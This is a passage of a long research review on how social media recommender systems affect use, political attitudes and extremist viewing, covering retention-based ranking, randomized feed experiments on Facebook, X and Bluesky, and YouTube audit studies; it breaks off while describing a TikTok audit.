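"Improve" here means that people watched more. The study did not measure sleep, or whether people were glad the next morning that they had stayed up. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, a system can get better at predicting the impulsive self while making the reflective self worse off. The campaign was meant to help the reflective self, but the training signal recorded only that someone had watched a clip at 2 a.m. and then kept watching.

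The mix of content changed only slightly. In the eight weeks after the campaign, civic-news videos made up a smaller share of the treatment group's feed, but the platform recommended about 0.5% more of them because people were watching more overall. The experiment is therefore much better evidence that a brief change can have lasting effects on use than that such a change can deprive a community of news.

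### Ranking for return visits

If short-term engagement is a poor guide, a platform could instead rank posts by their contribution to long-run use, though it would have to estimate that contribution indirectly. Cunningham and colleagues describe two ways to estimate which ranking weights would maximise retention. One is to run experiments, but these have to be large and long, so a company can try only a few combinations of weights. The other is to analyse ordinary usage records. These are plentiful, but people who comment a lot may differ from those who don't in ways that also affect how long they stay. Workshop participants had a rule of thumb that actions requiring more time or effort, such as writing a long comment or saving a post, matter more for retention than quick ones.

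Many platforms also ask users about individual posts and train a model to predict everyone else's answers. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop did so. One reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions account for only about 4% of the variation. Even so, Facebook cut views of misinformation by 12% in a 15-day test in 2020 by using predictions of whether users would call a post "worth your time" to rank political content. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models was associated with long-term retention, but other models were not, and Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence on this.

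In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) at Meta asked people immediately after a recommended video how likely they were to return to the platform to see more posts like it. They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025. A model that used people's past behaviour to predict whether they would return the next day was right 78% of the time. Adding people's answers to the model raised this to 83%, whereas adding answers about whether the video was worth their time or matched their interests made no significant difference.

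A measure can predict whether people return without identifying what makes them return. Someone who opens the app every morning may answer "very likely" regardless of what they just watched, and records of past behaviour may not fully capture that habit, so the live test is more informative. Bakhshi and colleagues trained a model to estimate the probability that a user would give a positive answer about a video. They raised the video's score if the probability was above 0.76, lowered it if the probability was below 0.38, and left it unchanged in between.

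Over 14 days, sessions per user rose by 0.030%, or three extra sessions in every ten thousand, with a margin of error of 0.026 percentage points. The effects on quality were larger, with reported content falling by 1.36% and clicks on "not interested" by 2.6%. The paper's title refers to "long-term user value", but Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot establish this by predicting next-day return and testing for two weeks. YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos looked like a failure for more than two weeks.

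### What a retention goal rewards

Defenders of the platforms can argue from the reversals that a company that wants to keep its users has its own reasons to get rid of clickbait and excessive notifications. Facebook lowers the ranking of copied posts, links to ad farms, and headlines that exaggerate or withhold information. Cunningham reports that in most such cases, Facebook's experiments confirmed a gain in long-run retention.

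The pressure works only if managers wait for the later result and believe it. According to the publisher's description of Horwitz's book, fixes for Facebook's harms often reduced engagement by tenths of a percent, which was more than its leaders would accept. Demoting clickbait on Facebook and tabloid-style videos on YouTube also reduced engagement by tenths of a percent at first. A company that rejects changes because of such early losses will reject some that would have made up for them later.

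Other harmful material may keep people coming back for as long as it stays on the platform. Facebook asked users whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world", and found that widely seen posts were more likely to be rated bad. A team then trained a model to demote posts that users would probably rate bad. According to *Roiled by election, Facebook struggles to balance civility and growth*, a news report, early tests reduced the visibility of objectionable content but also the number of times people opened Facebook. In its summary, the team called the results good except for the fall in sessions, "which motivated us to try a different approach".

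This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the loss appeared in early tests and might have reversed, as YouTube's did. Cunningham also observes more broadly that demoting abuse, hate speech and hyper-partisan politics often reduces retention, but this rests largely on experience inside the industry. Some outside evidence supports it. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues (2023) filtered the most toxic 7% of content out of people's Facebook feeds and estimated that those people consumed 20% less content overall. Cunningham doubts the figure because the drop is far larger than the amount removed and people who disliked the filter may have left the study.

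Companies' spending suggests that retention is not their main reason for removing such content. Cunningham estimates that moderation often makes up about 5% of a platform's costs, although its effects on retention are typically 0.1% or less. Advertisers, app stores, regulators, journalists and the companies' own staff press for moderation, and some executives consider it a moral duty. These pressures can be strong, but they depend on outsiders knowing about a harm and caring about the people it affects, which may be less likely in a small country that brings in little advertising revenue.

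Misinformation falls between the two cases. A false headline about a miracle diet eventually disappoints its readers, so a platform with a retention goal has a reason to demote it. A false story about a rival party or ethnic group could get someone killed, but it may never disappoint its readers, because they have little occasion to find out that it was false and may enjoy having their suspicions confirmed. A retention goal may therefore give the platform no reason to demote it.

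The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) proposes requiring platforms to run holdouts of 12 months or more, publish the combined results and submit to independent audits. A year would have been long enough to catch the reversal in the notification test. Platforms could also survey users in these experiments about hostility and trust, which would reveal harms, at least among users, that keep people on the platform.

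Holdouts for the gravest harms have an ethical limit as well as a statistical one, because some people must go without the protection. Meta already exempts a small sample of rule-breaking content from immediate enforcement to measure what enforcement achieves. Leaving clickbait in some people's feeds for two years to learn its effects is tolerable, but few people would accept a company leaving up calls to attack a minority to measure how many attacks followed.

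## Independent experiments on feeds and political attitudes

The long-running company tests mostly measured how much people used a platform. To learn whether a feed also changes what people think, researchers have to alter the feeds of a random group of people and then survey them. Academic researchers have done this several times in the United States since 2020, mostly around elections. They have most often studied affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. They usually measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party's supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

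### Three months on a chronological feed

During the 2020 US election, a group of academics ran several experiments with Meta. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the best known of them. The researchers gave a random sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political posts and more untrustworthy content. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil language and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences.

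However, their affective polarization, disagreement over policy and political knowledge did not detectably differ from those of people who kept the ranked feed. The sample was large enough to detect a shift in affective polarization of about 0.03 standard deviations, so this is good evidence against a larger average effect from changing the feed over this period.

But turning off Meta's ranking had several effects, which may have worked against each other. Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views* explains that people saw more untrustworthy content because the ranking demotes sources that repeatedly share misinformation. Turning it off removed that protection, but also any boost it gave divisive posts.

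In another experiment from the project, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan and colleagues cut the content that 23,377 Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by about a third. These users saw more content from sources with opposing political views and less uncivil language, but none of eight attitude measures changed detectably. A further experiment removed reshared posts from people's feeds, again with no detectable effect on polarization.

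Ranking seems to affect how people feel immediately after reading. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked Twitter users how individual tweets made them feel about each political side. Compared with tweets from the chronological timeline, tweets from the engagement-based timeline made users feel better about their own side and worse about the other. These reactions might add up, or they might fade before the next survey.

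### Emergency measures during the study

During the 2020 experiment, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking to limit false claims of voter fraud, so the ranked feed differed from the usual one. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) criticise the original paper for not reporting these changes. They found in a separate Meta dataset that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% in a period that overlapped with the experiment.

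Guess and colleagues reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency changes lowered the ranked feed's share by 24% throughout the study, the usual ranking would have shown only about 22% less than the chronological feed (0.591 / 0.76 = 0.78). This estimate is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and the drop began only around election day, about six weeks into the experiment.

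The criticism mainly concerns what people saw, but it also affects how the results on attitudes can be read. The experiment compared the chronological feed with an unusually restrained ranked feed, and the ordinary ranking might have compared less favorably. Guess and colleagues cautioned that a different ranking system might have given different results, but readers could not tell from their paper that the ranking had changed partway through. Although the researchers registered their plans in advance, platforms do not register changes to their algorithms. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company could therefore change its ranking to improve its image while it knows that researchers are studying it.

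### Switching the algorithm on

Participants in the 2020 experiments were already used to ranked feeds, so the researchers could measure only what happened when they took ranking away. On X in 2023, some users had chosen a chronological feed, which allowed Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, to test the effects of both adding and removing ranking. They did this without X's cooperation. Their results cover 4,965 active American users, whom they randomly assigned to the algorithmic For You feed or the chronological feed for about seven weeks that summer. They paid participants to stay on the assigned feed, and 85% reported that they mostly or always did.

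Among people who began on the chronological feed, those who switched to For You became more conservative on policy and current events than those who stayed. The difference was 0.12 standard deviations on an index of all these questions (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). For example, those who switched were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. They also gave more priority to issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. The shift came mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed.

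People who switched the other way, from For You to the chronological feed, ended with about the same opinions as those who stayed on For You. This comparison involved three times as many people, so a small sample does not explain why their opinions did not move back. Neither switch changed affective polarization or the party people identified with.

#### Following accounts the algorithm had found

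Gauthier and colleagues propose that people keep following accounts they discovered through the algorithm. They collected the first 100 posts in both feeds from participants who installed a browser extension. Compared with the chronological feed, conservative posts were about 20% more common in the For You feed, liberal posts about 3% and posts by political activists 27%. Posts by news organisations were 58% less common.

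Among participants whose follows the researchers could check, 11.7% of those who had moved to For You then followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Users who return to the chronological feed still see posts from accounts they followed while on For You. At the end of the study, posts by conservative accounts took up 9 percentage points more of the chronological feed for people who had spent the seven weeks on For You. This last result comes from only the 599 participants who ran the extension at that stage.

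New follows probably explain only part of the initial shift. If the extra 3.7% of people who followed a conservative account were the only ones whose attitudes changed, each would have had to move by more than three standard deviations to produce the average shift of 0.12. More of the shift must have come from reading the For You feed itself, or from people who already followed conservatives and added more.

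The explanation also relies on comparing two different groups of people. Only 1,206 of the 4,965 participants began on the chronological feed, which they must have chosen, because For You was the default. They were slightly older, more likely to have a degree and more likely to use X for news. Adjusting for such differences did not change the result, but people who choose their own feed may differ in other ways, such as wanting more control, and may react differently to unfamiliar posts. A direct test would move the same people onto For You and then off it, and survey them at each stage.

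#### What this means for the earlier null results

If Gauthier and colleagues are right, the 2020 experiments could have missed opinions that Facebook's ranking had already helped form, because participants kept the friends, Pages and groups they had added while using the ranked feed.

This argument is more persuasive for policy opinions than for hostility between parties. In the X experiment, even switching the algorithm on changed an index of affective polarization and partisanship by only an estimated −0.004 standard deviations. The result therefore provides no evidence that the Facebook experiment missed an effect on hostility, though seven weeks may have been too short for one to develop.

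The conservative direction of the shift may not be typical either. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the data scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues that the algorithm amplifies highly engaging political content, which in this setting happened to be conservative. The same kind of ranking could favour different views in another country. A move towards one party's priorities does not in itself harm a community. The result matters here because a live recommender caused a preference shift, and removing the recommender did not produce the opposite shift.

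### Moving hostile posts up or down

Switching between ranked and chronological feeds changes many things at once. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) instead reranked only posts that expressed partisan animosity. They studied 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X during the 2024 presidential campaign. The preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), describes the method in detail.

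Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their For You feed before it appeared. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices, support for partisan violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four features counted as hostile. These made up about a tenth of what participants saw before the researchers changed the feeds.

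After three days of normal use, the researchers altered the feeds for seven days. In one experiment they pushed hostile posts far down the feed, which cut participants' exposure to them by 91%. In a parallel experiment they added hostile posts that matched each participant's politics, which raised exposure by 23%. Each experiment had its own control group.

| Outcome, compared with the control group | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
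|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, final survey | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked within the feed | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Anger, asked within the feed | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, asked within the feed | −3.7 | +4.4 |

All of these outcomes are on 100-point scales. If ratings of the other party have a standard deviation of 25 points, the changes in the final survey are about 0.08 and 0.10 standard deviations, or roughly three times the smallest effect the 2020 experiment could reliably detect. One reason for the difference may be that politics is a small part of what people see on Facebook, while the X study accepted only people whose feeds were at least 5% political. On average, about a third of the posts the X participants saw were political, so there was more political content to change.

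The estimates are imprecise. The confidence interval for the gain in warmth runs from 0.15 to 4.06 points, so the true effect could be almost nothing or nearly twice the estimate. Oddly, a 91% cut and a 23% increase had effects of about the same size. The added posts may have been unusually conspicuous, or the similarity may be a coincidence.

Piccardi and colleagues compare the size of the change in warmth to about three years of the long-term rise in American affective polarization. The comparison does not indicate how long the change lasted. The final survey took place the day after the experiment, by which time the differences in anger and sadness were no longer significant.

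Reports differ on whether calmer feeds reduce engagement with the platform. In the preprint, people shown fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of posts, compared with 4.96% in the control group, but neither this difference nor the one in time spent was statistically significant. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, a news report on the published version, describes slight falls in both time and likes. The preprint's differences were in the same direction, so the two accounts differ mainly on whether the falls were statistically significant.

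### Five algorithms on three platforms

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used the same approach for longer and on more platforms. They invited researchers to submit alternative ranking algorithms, chose three with the help of expert judges, and added two of their own. A browser extension applied the five algorithms to people's feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X around the 2024 US election. The researchers randomly assigned 9,386 people to one of the algorithms or to a control group with the platforms' usual ranking.

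| Algorithm | What it did to the feed | Affective polarization, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | No significant change |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults, moral outrage and similar posts | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that broke with stereotypes of Democrats or Republicans | No significant change |
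| Diverse Approval | Replaced political and social posts with ones that a language model expected both parties' supporters to value | No significant change |
| Add News | Inserted news from 95 credible outlets with varied politics | −0.044 |

Affective polarization fell by an average of 0.027 standard deviations across all five. The gap between people's ratings of the two parties narrowed by 1.5 points, partly because participants rated their own party less warmly. Stray and colleagues compare this with the 2.1 points in Piccardi and colleagues' study, but that figure covers only warmth towards the other party.

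Trust in people in general also rose by 1.7 points out of 100. The researchers found no significant effect on support for partisan violence, beliefs about the other side's support for it, empathy with the other side, well-being or knowledge of the news. People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly under Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. The researchers cannot explain this pattern. Diverse Approval, however, reduced time on X.

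The polarization result passed the usual 5% threshold, but the researchers had registered ten main outcomes. If a study tests ten unrelated outcomes and nothing has a real effect, it has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Stray and colleagues find it encouraging that the estimates for all five algorithms point towards less polarization. However, all five were compared with the same control group, so if polarization in that group happened to be a little high, every algorithm would look helpful. Piccardi and colleagues' experiment makes a real effect more plausible, since it found a change in the same direction with different participants.

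#### People who dropped out

| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Installed the extension | 17,095 |
| Kept it for at least a week | 9,386 |
| Answered the survey before the election | 5,700 |
| Answered the final survey in January | 3,739 |

The early losses do not bias the comparison, because the extension left everyone's feed in its original order for at least the first 14 days, so the algorithms could not have affected who kept it for a week. The later losses could matter more, because only 40% of the 9,386 answered the final survey. Stray and colleagues found no sign that people dropped out at different rates under different algorithms, but different kinds of people could still have left. For example, Add News might drive away people who dislike the other party, while those who leave the ordinary feed are just bored. The remaining Add News group would then look less hostile even though nobody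 had changed their mind. The results also come from people willing to keep a research tool on their computer for months, who may not respond as other users do.

#### Only on desktop computers

The extension could not change feeds on phones, where most social media use takes place. The researchers recruited people who said that at least 30% of their use was on desktop computers, so some may have seen the ordinary ranking for up to 70% of their time. If the effect is proportional to the share of the feed that changes, changing the whole feed would produce a drop of at most about 0.09 standard deviations (0.027 / 0.3). The effect may not be proportional, especially if people get most of their political posts on one device.

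#### Had the effect settled?

Stray and colleagues suspect that they measured an equilibrium, meaning that the effect had reached its lasting size. The study is described as six months long, but participants had used the new algorithms for only three to four months by the final survey. Some Facebook participants had used them for less time, because Diverse Approval began there only on 21 October, about twelve weeks before the January survey. The argument for an equilibrium is that users generally adjust to a changed algorithm within about three months. That figure comes from industry experience with how people respond to platforms, and feelings about a rival party may take much longer to settle.

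The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team's own summary, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, calls the effects of an algorithmic change "permanent, and potentially compounding". An effect that is still compounding has not reached equilibrium, so the two descriptions cannot both be right. Comparing the effect before the election with the effect in January would help decide between them, though the election itself could also have changed how people felt. Testing whether the effect is permanent would require surveying participants again after they removed the extension.

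### Slanted videos, outrage and toxic posts

A feed could also polarize people by showing them only one side. Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in experiments modelled on YouTube and stated their result in the title, *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. Stray and colleagues class the work with laboratory studies on simulated platforms, which they caution may not predict what happens on real ones. Experiments with short exposure also cannot test whether interest grows slowly, as it does in Jiang and colleagues' model.

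In another experiment, William Brady's team built three feeds on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders supply their own ranking, and randomly assigned 2,000 American users to them for eight weeks around the 2024 election. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026), the engagement-based feed showed about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. Users of the engagement-based feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, but they did not post, like or share differently, at least within two months.

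The third feed demoted toxic posts and posts by very frequent posters. After the election, its users reported enjoying Bluesky more than users of the engagement-based feed did. This fits the increase in time on X in the Ranking Challenge better than it fits the decreases on Facebook and Reddit. Bluesky's users lean left, which limits what the experiment can show about contact between the parties.

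Hiding toxic posts may harm the mental health of the people who would have read them. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) hid toxic posts and comments from randomly chosen desktop users of Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks. The study had 664 participants and measured mental health rather than political attitudes. Symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding the same proportion of posts at random from another group did not change its members' mental health, so a shorter feed does not explain the result.

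The researchers' main explanation for the harm is that users lost contact with other people. Loneliness rose by 0.34 standard deviations, and the harm was greater for people who saw more posts from peers and fewer from large accounts. Most of the hidden political posts with a clear political side came from the user's own side. A filter that hides a friend's angry post about the election can therefore also hide the fact that the friend is upset. The Ranking Challenge, which mostly reordered or replaced posts, found no effect on well-being.

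Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues do not conclude that moderation is harmful overall, and they cite evidence that reducing hateful content can reduce hate crimes. Their experiment measured the loss to readers when posts were hidden, but could not measure the benefit to people whom those posts insulted or threatened, many of whom would not have been in the sample.

### The results side by side

| Experiment | Duration | Sample | Intervention | Result |
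|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | 3 months | Facebook and Instagram users | Chronological feed | No detectable change in attitudes |
| Nyhan and colleagues | 2020 election campaign | 23,377 Facebook users | A third less from like-minded sources | No detectable change in attitudes |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 7 weeks | 4,965 X users | Algorithm switched on or off | On: opinions 0.12 standard deviations more conservative. Off: no change. Affective polarization unchanged |
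| Piccardi and colleagues | 10 days, 7 with altered feeds | 1,256 X users | Fewer or more hostile political posts | 2.1 points warmer or 2.5 points colder towards the other party |
| Stray and colleagues | 6 months, with the last survey after 3 to 4 months of treatment | 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X | Five alternative algorithms | Affective polarization down 0.027 standard deviations |
| Liu and colleagues | Short exposure | Users of a simulated platform | Slanted video recommendations | Limited effects on polarization |
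| Brady's team | 8 weeks | 2,000 Bluesky users | Three different rankings | Network seemed more hostile under engagement-based ranking |
| Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues | 6 weeks | 664 users of Facebook, X and Reddit | Toxic posts hidden | Symptoms of anxiety and depression up 0.15 standard deviations |

The Ranking Challenge found a small reduction and Guess and colleagues' study found no detectable change, but the two may have measured similar effects. The Ranking Challenge's average effect was 0.027 standard deviations, slightly smaller than the 0.03 that Guess and colleagues' study could reliably detect.

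The kind of intervention also seems to matter. Swapping a ranked feed for a chronological one, or the reverse, did not change affective polarization on Facebook, Instagram or X. Ranking hostile posts lower did change it, both in Piccardi and colleagues' study and under one of the Ranking Challenge's algorithms. The content of the posts may matter more for hostility than whether an algorithm chose them. If so, the effect of engagement-based ranking depends on how much hostile material it promotes, which varies between platforms and over time. In Piccardi and colleagues' data, political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones.

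### The parts of the loop left fixed

The experiments interrupted the feedback loop at different points. In Guess and colleagues' chronological feed, engagement no longer affected ranking, so liking a post did not bring more posts like it. Participants kept their existing connections and could still change whom they followed.

Gauthier and colleagues left the feedback loop between each user and X's algorithm intact. The algorithm could keep learning from participants' responses, and participants could follow the accounts it suggested. Their experiment is therefore the closest to ordinary use, and the only one that found signs of lasting changes in what people see.

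In Piccardi and colleagues' study, the Ranking Challenge and the toxicity experiment, the researchers' rules for sorting or hiding posts did not learn from participants' clicks. Nyhan and colleagues likewise chose how much like-minded content to remove, regardless of how participants responded. A live platform that adopted one of these rules would probably keep adjusting its other predictions to users' behavior. If people stopped to read the few hostile posts that remained, for instance, the system might select similar posts that the rule did not catch.

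The experiments on live platforms all barely changed the supply of posts, a limit Milli and colleagues raise about the 2020 study. Stray and colleagues expect a full release of their algorithms to reduce polarization further, since less hostile users would share less hostile posts and producers would have a reason to change their tone. That is plausible, but producers might also learn to write posts that score well as "bridging" but are just as divisive.

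Participants' friends and neighbours still saw feeds with the usual ranking, and the researchers surveyed only the participants. Most participants were Americans rating Democrats and Republicans, so the results are weak evidence about places where a rumour can start a riot.

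## Audits and browsing records of live systems

Researchers can also audit a platform, which means testing it from the outside by recording what it recommends. Unlike the experiments on real users' feeds, an audit does not change the ranking anyone sees.

YouTube is the main case. The company attributes about 70% of watch time to its recommendations. In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci suggested that YouTube might be one of the century's most powerful instruments of radicalisation. Critics feared a "rabbit hole", in which each suggested video is a little more extreme than the last. Researchers using different methods have since disagreed about whether this happens.

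### What each design holds constant

In the simplest design, researchers script automated accounts, often called sock puppets. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) describes how these accounts use the platform like real users while researchers record and compare the recommendations they receive. In a second design, real people let researchers record their browsing. A third design combines the two. Several bots replay a real person's viewing history, and then one continues with that person's choices while the others follow only recommendations.

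| Design | Held constant | Varies | Left unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted bots | How the account behaves | The viewing history it starts with | What real people would click |
| Records of real users | Nothing | People's choices and their recommendations, together | What people would have watched without recommendations |
| Bots paired with a real user | The viewing history up to a switch | Whether the person or the recommender chooses next | How earlier recommendations shaped the person |

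### Bots that follow every suggestion

In *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) trained 100,000 bots by having each watch 100 videos, for 30 seconds each, from one of five political categories between very left and very right. They then recorded each bot's homepage and had the bot follow the "up next" recommendations for 20 steps.

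They estimated a video's slant from the people who shared it on Twitter. If R is the number of prominent right-wing accounts those people follow and L the number of left-wing ones, then

slant = (R − L)/(R + L)

A video with R = 30 and L = 10 scores 20/40 = 0.5, on a scale from −1 to +1.

YouTube mostly recommended videos that matched a bot's politics. The first video on the homepage was very right for 65.5% of very-right bots and very left for 58.0% of very-left ones. But following the recommendations hardly made the recommended videos more extreme. Over 20 steps, the average slant of matching videos moved from 0.77 to 0.79 for very-right bots and from −0.75 to −0.79 for very-left ones.

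The clearest drift was towards channels that earlier researchers had listed as problematic. Their share of recommendations rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth, then declined somewhat. About 36% of bots encountered at least one such recommendation, and the total was roughly 90,000, or slightly less than one per bot on average. The list was broad, with 4,150 channels that included QAnon and white-identity channels but also ones labelled "religious conservative" and "socialist".

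*YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, stated in its summary that YouTube directs users to "increasingly radical content". The published version reports no meaningful increase in ideological extremity and raises concern only about the problematic channels. News coverage or policy papers that cite the 2022 version may therefore overstate the result.

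Bot studies also disagree about which political side YouTube favours. Haroon and colleagues found signs of a right-wing bias, because even bots trained on an equal mix of very-left and very-right videos got right-leaning homepages. *YouTube’s recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, based on 360 bots, reached the opposite conclusion. Its bots each had a Google account, whereas Haroon and colleagues' bots were logged out and YouTube recognised them by cookies. This difference might matter, but no test has isolated the reason for the disagreement.

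### What people actually watched

In *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2020) used the desktop browsing records of 309,813 Americans from 2016 to 2019. The group whose political viewing was mainly far-right made up about 0.05% of users and shrank slightly after late 2016, but far-right videos' share of all watch time rose from 0.17% to 0.30%. Viewing did not become more extreme during a session, and people who watched far-right videos also tended to visit far-right websites.

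These records cover the years when the rabbit hole was supposed to be at its worst, so YouTube's later changes can't explain the lack of drift within sessions. But the records contain only the videos people opened, not the ones YouTube offered them. Recommendations also accounted for about 40% of views of extreme videos, with 8.5% coming from the homepage and 31.8% from recommendations shown with other videos, according to Haroon and colleagues' 2022 summary of the study.

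Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, used a browser extension to save the YouTube pages that 1,181 Americans opened between July and December 2020, including the recommendations on those pages. The extension collected data for a median of 133 days per person. The researchers used the wording of the "Subscribe" button to work out whether a viewer subscribed to a channel.

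Researchers classified 322 YouTube channels as "alternative", meaning that the channels present discredited views as unfairly marginalised, and 290 as extremist. A small group of people did most of the viewing of both kinds. Many of them had expressed strong racial resentment or hostility to women in a 2018 survey, and they often subscribed to the channels or arrived through links on other sites. Only 3% of participants who subscribed to none of these channels watched a video from one after YouTube recommended it.

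Three percent of YouTube's roughly 250 million American users would be 7.5 million people, but that figure includes anyone who watched even one recommended episode of Joe Rogan's show. His show accounted for more than a fifth of the time participants spent on alternative channels. Chen and colleagues regard their estimate as a lower bound on rabbit holes, and caution that the people most susceptible to extremist videos may have been radicalised before 2019.

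Browsing records like these seldom establish cause and effect. If someone watches more extreme videos each month, the recommender may be causing the change or only responding to it. *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 studies and lists this as the main weakness of observational research.

### Handing the choice to the recommender

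Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, tried to separate the recommender's effect from users' own choices. They selected 125 viewing histories from a panel of 87,988 people, 32 of them centrist and 93 with substantial far-right viewing. For each history, four bots watched the first 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about each bot. One bot then watched the person's next 60 videos. Of the other three, one picked the top "up next" video, one a random video from the sidebar and one a random video from the homepage.

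The researchers define a user's preference as

preference = partisanship of what the person watched − partisanship of what the rule-following bot watched

A positive gap means that the person chose more partisan videos than the recommender would have supplied. The gap was small for centrists and grew with the amount of far-right content in a person's viewing history. Other things being equal, each far-right video among the first 60 widened the gap with the "up next" bot by about 0.003 points. Thirty such videos would add 0.09 points, slightly more than one standard deviation of the partisanship score. For heavy viewers of far-right videos, YouTube's suggestions were therefore more moderate than the videos they chose next themselves.

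The recommender also adapted when a viewer's habits changed. In a second experiment, bots with far-right histories switched to a centrist person's viewing history. Far-right videos almost disappeared from the sidebar within 30 to 40 videos, whether the bot had first watched 30 or 120 far-right videos. A few still appeared on the homepage after 90 videos, and the homepage adjusted more slowly for bots with longer far-right histories. A viewer who loses interest in the far right can therefore stop getting most of these recommendations fairly quickly, but the experiment can't show how often people lose interest while the recommendations continue.

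### Why the YouTube studies disagree

The conclusions conflict less than they appear to, because the researchers used different baselines. Haroon and colleagues compared a bot's later recommendations with its earlier ones, while Hosseinmardi and colleagues compared recommendations with a real person's choices. Recommendations could become slightly worse as a bot follows them and still be milder than what a committed far-right viewer would choose.

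A comparison of averages can also miss a change in something rare. If problematic videos rise from 1.2% to 2.5% of recommendations, and each added video is 0.2 points further right than the one it replaces, average partisanship rises by 0.013 × 0.2 = 0.0026. That is about 3% of a standard deviation on Hosseinmardi and colleagues' scale, so their comparison of averages could easily miss the increase that Haroon and colleagues measured.

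The largest difference between audits and browsing records may be in how the viewers behave. Haroon and colleagues' bots accepted every suggestion, and 36% encountered a listed channel within 20 steps. In Chen and colleagues' study, 3% of non-subscribers followed a recommendation to one over several months. The bot study's much longer list of channels and the studies' different dates explain part of this twelvefold gap. But people also decline most suggestions, and Stray and colleagues warn that bots that click mechanically can greatly overstate how much extreme content a recommender delivers.

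Together, the studies are fairly strong evidence that YouTube was not steering large numbers of ordinary American viewers to extremist channels after 2019, but weaker evidence about rare cases. YouTube also hosted these channels and recommended them to subscribers, which may have kept an existing audience supplied with extremist videos.

### What people watch and what they say they want

Hosseinmardi and colleagues' "preference" is a record of behaviour, which may differ from what people say they want.

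Twitter's own experiment, which kept some users on a chronological timeline, showed which politicians and news outlets its ranking amplified, but not whether users welcomed the result. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a chronological timeline. They found that the algorithm amplified emotionally charged tweets hostile to the other political side, and that users did not prefer the political tweets it selected to those in the chronological timeline. At least for political tweets, then, more engagement did not mean that users were getting more of what they said they wanted.

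The researchers also explored ranking tweets by users' stated preferences. This reduced angry, partisan and hostile content, but may have increased the share of tweets that users already agreed with. A platform that ranked by survey answers instead of clicks could therefore have a calmer but more one-sided feed.

### TikTok before the 2024 election

TikTok selects nearly everything in its For You feed, which leaves people less choice than on YouTube, where they can search, subscribe and ignore the sidebar. In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) created 21 new accounts a week for 27 weeks, each on its own phone with a simulated location in New York, Texas or Georgia. They had most accounts play up to 400 videos from one party's supporters over a day, then whatever TikTok recommended for six days. Of 567 attempted runs,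 323 succeeded.

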